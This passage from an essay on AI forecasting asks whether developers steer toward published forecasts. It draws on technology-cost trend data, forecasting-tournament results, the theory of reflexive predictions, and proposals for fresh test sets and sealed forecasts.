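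Transistor costs fell by a factor of roughly 150 per decade. Under Farmer and Lafond's full formula, a typical ten-year forecast based on six years of data would be off by a factor of five or six. That would still be far better than assuming costs would stay the same.

Farmer and Lafond found no detectable bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had fewer technologies to test. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so the test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it would have been in practice.

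A simple trend predicted the cost of polystyrene quite well, though its makers presumably weren't trying to keep up with a famous public chart. Lasting trends are therefore common even without such a chart, so a lasting AI trend is only weak evidence of steering.

The same data allow a rough check for the extra steadiness that steering should produce. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress generally had more variable progress:

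variability = 0.02 + 0.76 × average yearly improvement

Both quantities are in natural logarithms. For transistors, the formula gives a variability of 0.40, but the actual figure was 0.24, so their progress was unusually steady. Memory chips, which the industry's roadmaps scheduled in detail, had a variability of 0.38, about the same as the formula's 0.36. Hard disks had no forecast as famous as Moore's law, yet they were also steadier than expected, at 0.32 compared with 0.46. Three technologies are too few to be sure, and prices also depend on demand, but this is not the pattern one would expect if famous forecasts made costs much more regular.

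### How forecasters did on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters," people with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

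| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but they overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, a small fraction of what either group had forecast.

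Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate but still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favors simple rules.

The institute has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030.

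Wladawsky-Berger also reports that the average expert saw only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would match a scenario of rapid progress. That figure is easy to misread, because the question asked panelists to predict how people would later judge whether the world matched the scenario. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a reader explained the mistake.

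Panelists often disagree widely. Their median forecasts for the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, were low. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best model to solve at least 60% of it by 2030. By June 2026 the panel was also forecasting METR's time horizon, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Developers can read those forecasts as easily as METR's chart.

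### Whether steering explains the low forecasts

Steering toward these forecasts can't explain why they were too low. If k is between 0 and 1, the outcome lies between growth without steering and the forecast. Developers who followed a low forecast would therefore have slowed down and made it more accurate. The size of the errors suggests that developers ignored the forecasts.

The developers could still have been guided by something else, such as their rivals' scores. Preparation for the benchmarks probably contributed too. In the equal-practice experiment, it accounted for most of newer models' 7-point advantage on MMLU. A forecaster who expected only ordinary progress would have missed that gain. Preparation explains the Olympiad result less convincingly, because the contest uses new problems every year and human contestants also practice for it.

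Simpler explanations account for much of the forecasters' underestimation of AI progress. Participants made their forecasts in 2022, before the surge in AI chip sales began in 2023 and reasoning models arrived in 2024. Benchmark scores also follow an S-curve, so anyone who extended the slow early part in a straight line would have underestimated later scores. Superforecasters may also have learned from other subjects to expect little change, and predicting no change worked well on most of the tournament's questions.

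The four AI errors also count as fewer than four independent errors, because a single mistake about the general pace of AI would have made all four forecasts too low. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 for all four outcomes together only if the outcomes had been independent. The tournament is good evidence that forecasters misjudged the pace of AI, but it can't show much about why.

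### Why one curve can't identify a target

A forecast of 40% and actual growth of 35% are not enough to work out both k and undisturbed growth. They fit a k of 0 with undisturbed growth of 35%, a k of 0.5 with 30%, or a k of 0.75 with 20%. More years of data don't solve the problem, because undisturbed growth can change every year and nobody observes it.

Steering adds another possible explanation for trends whose ordinary explanations are already hard to tell apart. Moore's law relates progress to time, while Wright's law relates it to experience, with costs falling by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If costs fall by 20% with every doubling and total production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year, which is the same exponential curve that Moore's law would give. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts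 from both laws and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

A forecast that comes true is also weaker evidence for the forecaster's theory if people worked to fulfill it. Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) illustrates this with three voters who each toss a coin to choose between two candidates. An analyst predicts that candidate X will win because he believes that one of the voters will choose X. If he keeps quiet, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if his belief is true and a 1/4 chance if it is false, so a win is three times as likely if he is right.

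Now suppose that announcing the prediction makes a second voter choose X. X's chance of winning becomes 1 if the analyst is right and 1/2 if the analyst is wrong, so a win is only twice as likely in the first case. If the announcement guaranteed a win for X either way, the win would be no evidence for the analyst's theory. Kopec gives other cases in which publication makes a success stronger evidence for a theory, or turns it into evidence against the theory. We therefore can't discount every successful published prediction by the same amount, and need to know how people responded to each one.

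To measure steering, researchers need the published figure to change for a reason unrelated to capability. This happened in March 2026, when METR corrected a modeling mistake and lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The correction would have slightly changed the target for any developer following the trend line. But at the latest doubling time, a 20% change equals about five weeks of progress, so any response would probably be too small to detect.

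Adding more benchmarks helps less when developers can raise all the scores at once. Suppose progress on five benchmarks speeds up in the same year, and each speed-up is twice as likely if real ability has accelerated as if it hasn't. If the benchmarks were independent, the evidence would favor real acceleration by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1. But developers might have bought a large batch of practice environments that year and raised all five scores together. If the five always speed up together or not at all, they provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is still only 2 to 1. A private test, a count of finished projects and a survey of customers would be more informative than five more public programming benchmarks, because one training decision is less likely to affect all three.

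### What forecasters can do about it

Fresh tests are the most direct protection against contamination. An evaluator could write 500 tasks at once, divide them randomly into five sets of 100, and open one set each year. The sets would be about equally hard, which avoids the problem that made the rebuilt ImageNet test difficult to interpret. But with 100 tasks and scores near 50%, the evaluator couldn't be confident that a yearly gain of less than about 14 points was real. Running last year's models on this year's set would make the comparison more precise, if developers still offered those models. Once developers had seen the first set, they could practice the format of the rest.

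Keeping every task private prevents some of that practice, but then outsiders have to trust the evaluator. The dispute over FrontierMath showed how easily a sponsor's access to the tasks can damage that trust.

Forecasters can also predict what happens when people use AI. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while members of the public expected 10%. A developer can't raise this share by learning the layout of a test. But it depends on prices, laws and habits as well as ability, so a price cut could raise it even if models hadn't improved. Employers could also turn it into a target by rewarding staff for using AI. And because such outcomes appear only after people start using a new ability, someone who wants earlier warning may need a benchmark.

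Adjusting scores for preparation is quicker, but it adds uncertainty. If a benchmark score has risen by 16 points, give or take 3, and preparation accounts for 4 of them, give or take 4, the real gain is 12 points, give or take 5. Researchers can estimate the effect of preparation by giving every model the same practice, but they can rarely do this with the leading commercial models. Lucas's warning also applies, because a correction estimated on last year's models may be wrong once developers change how they train new ones.

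Recording forecasts before publishing them would help with k itself. A panel could forecast 20 measures of AI progress, publish ten of the forecasts at random, and leave the others sealed with a third party until the results were in. Developers couldn't respond to the sealed forecasts, so

1 − k = average error of published forecasts / average error of sealed forecasts

If the published forecasts were wrong by 5 points on average and the sealed ones by 10, k would be about 0.5. The panel would also need new tests to find out whether developers had closed the gap by building better models or by preparing for the existing tests.

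This experiment would work only for forecasts that developers notice, and most forecasts probably get too little attention for 20 of them to reveal an effect. It would also fail for the best-known curves, because anyone can extend METR's line themselves. And the panel would have to withhold half of its forecasts from policymakers and others who might need them.
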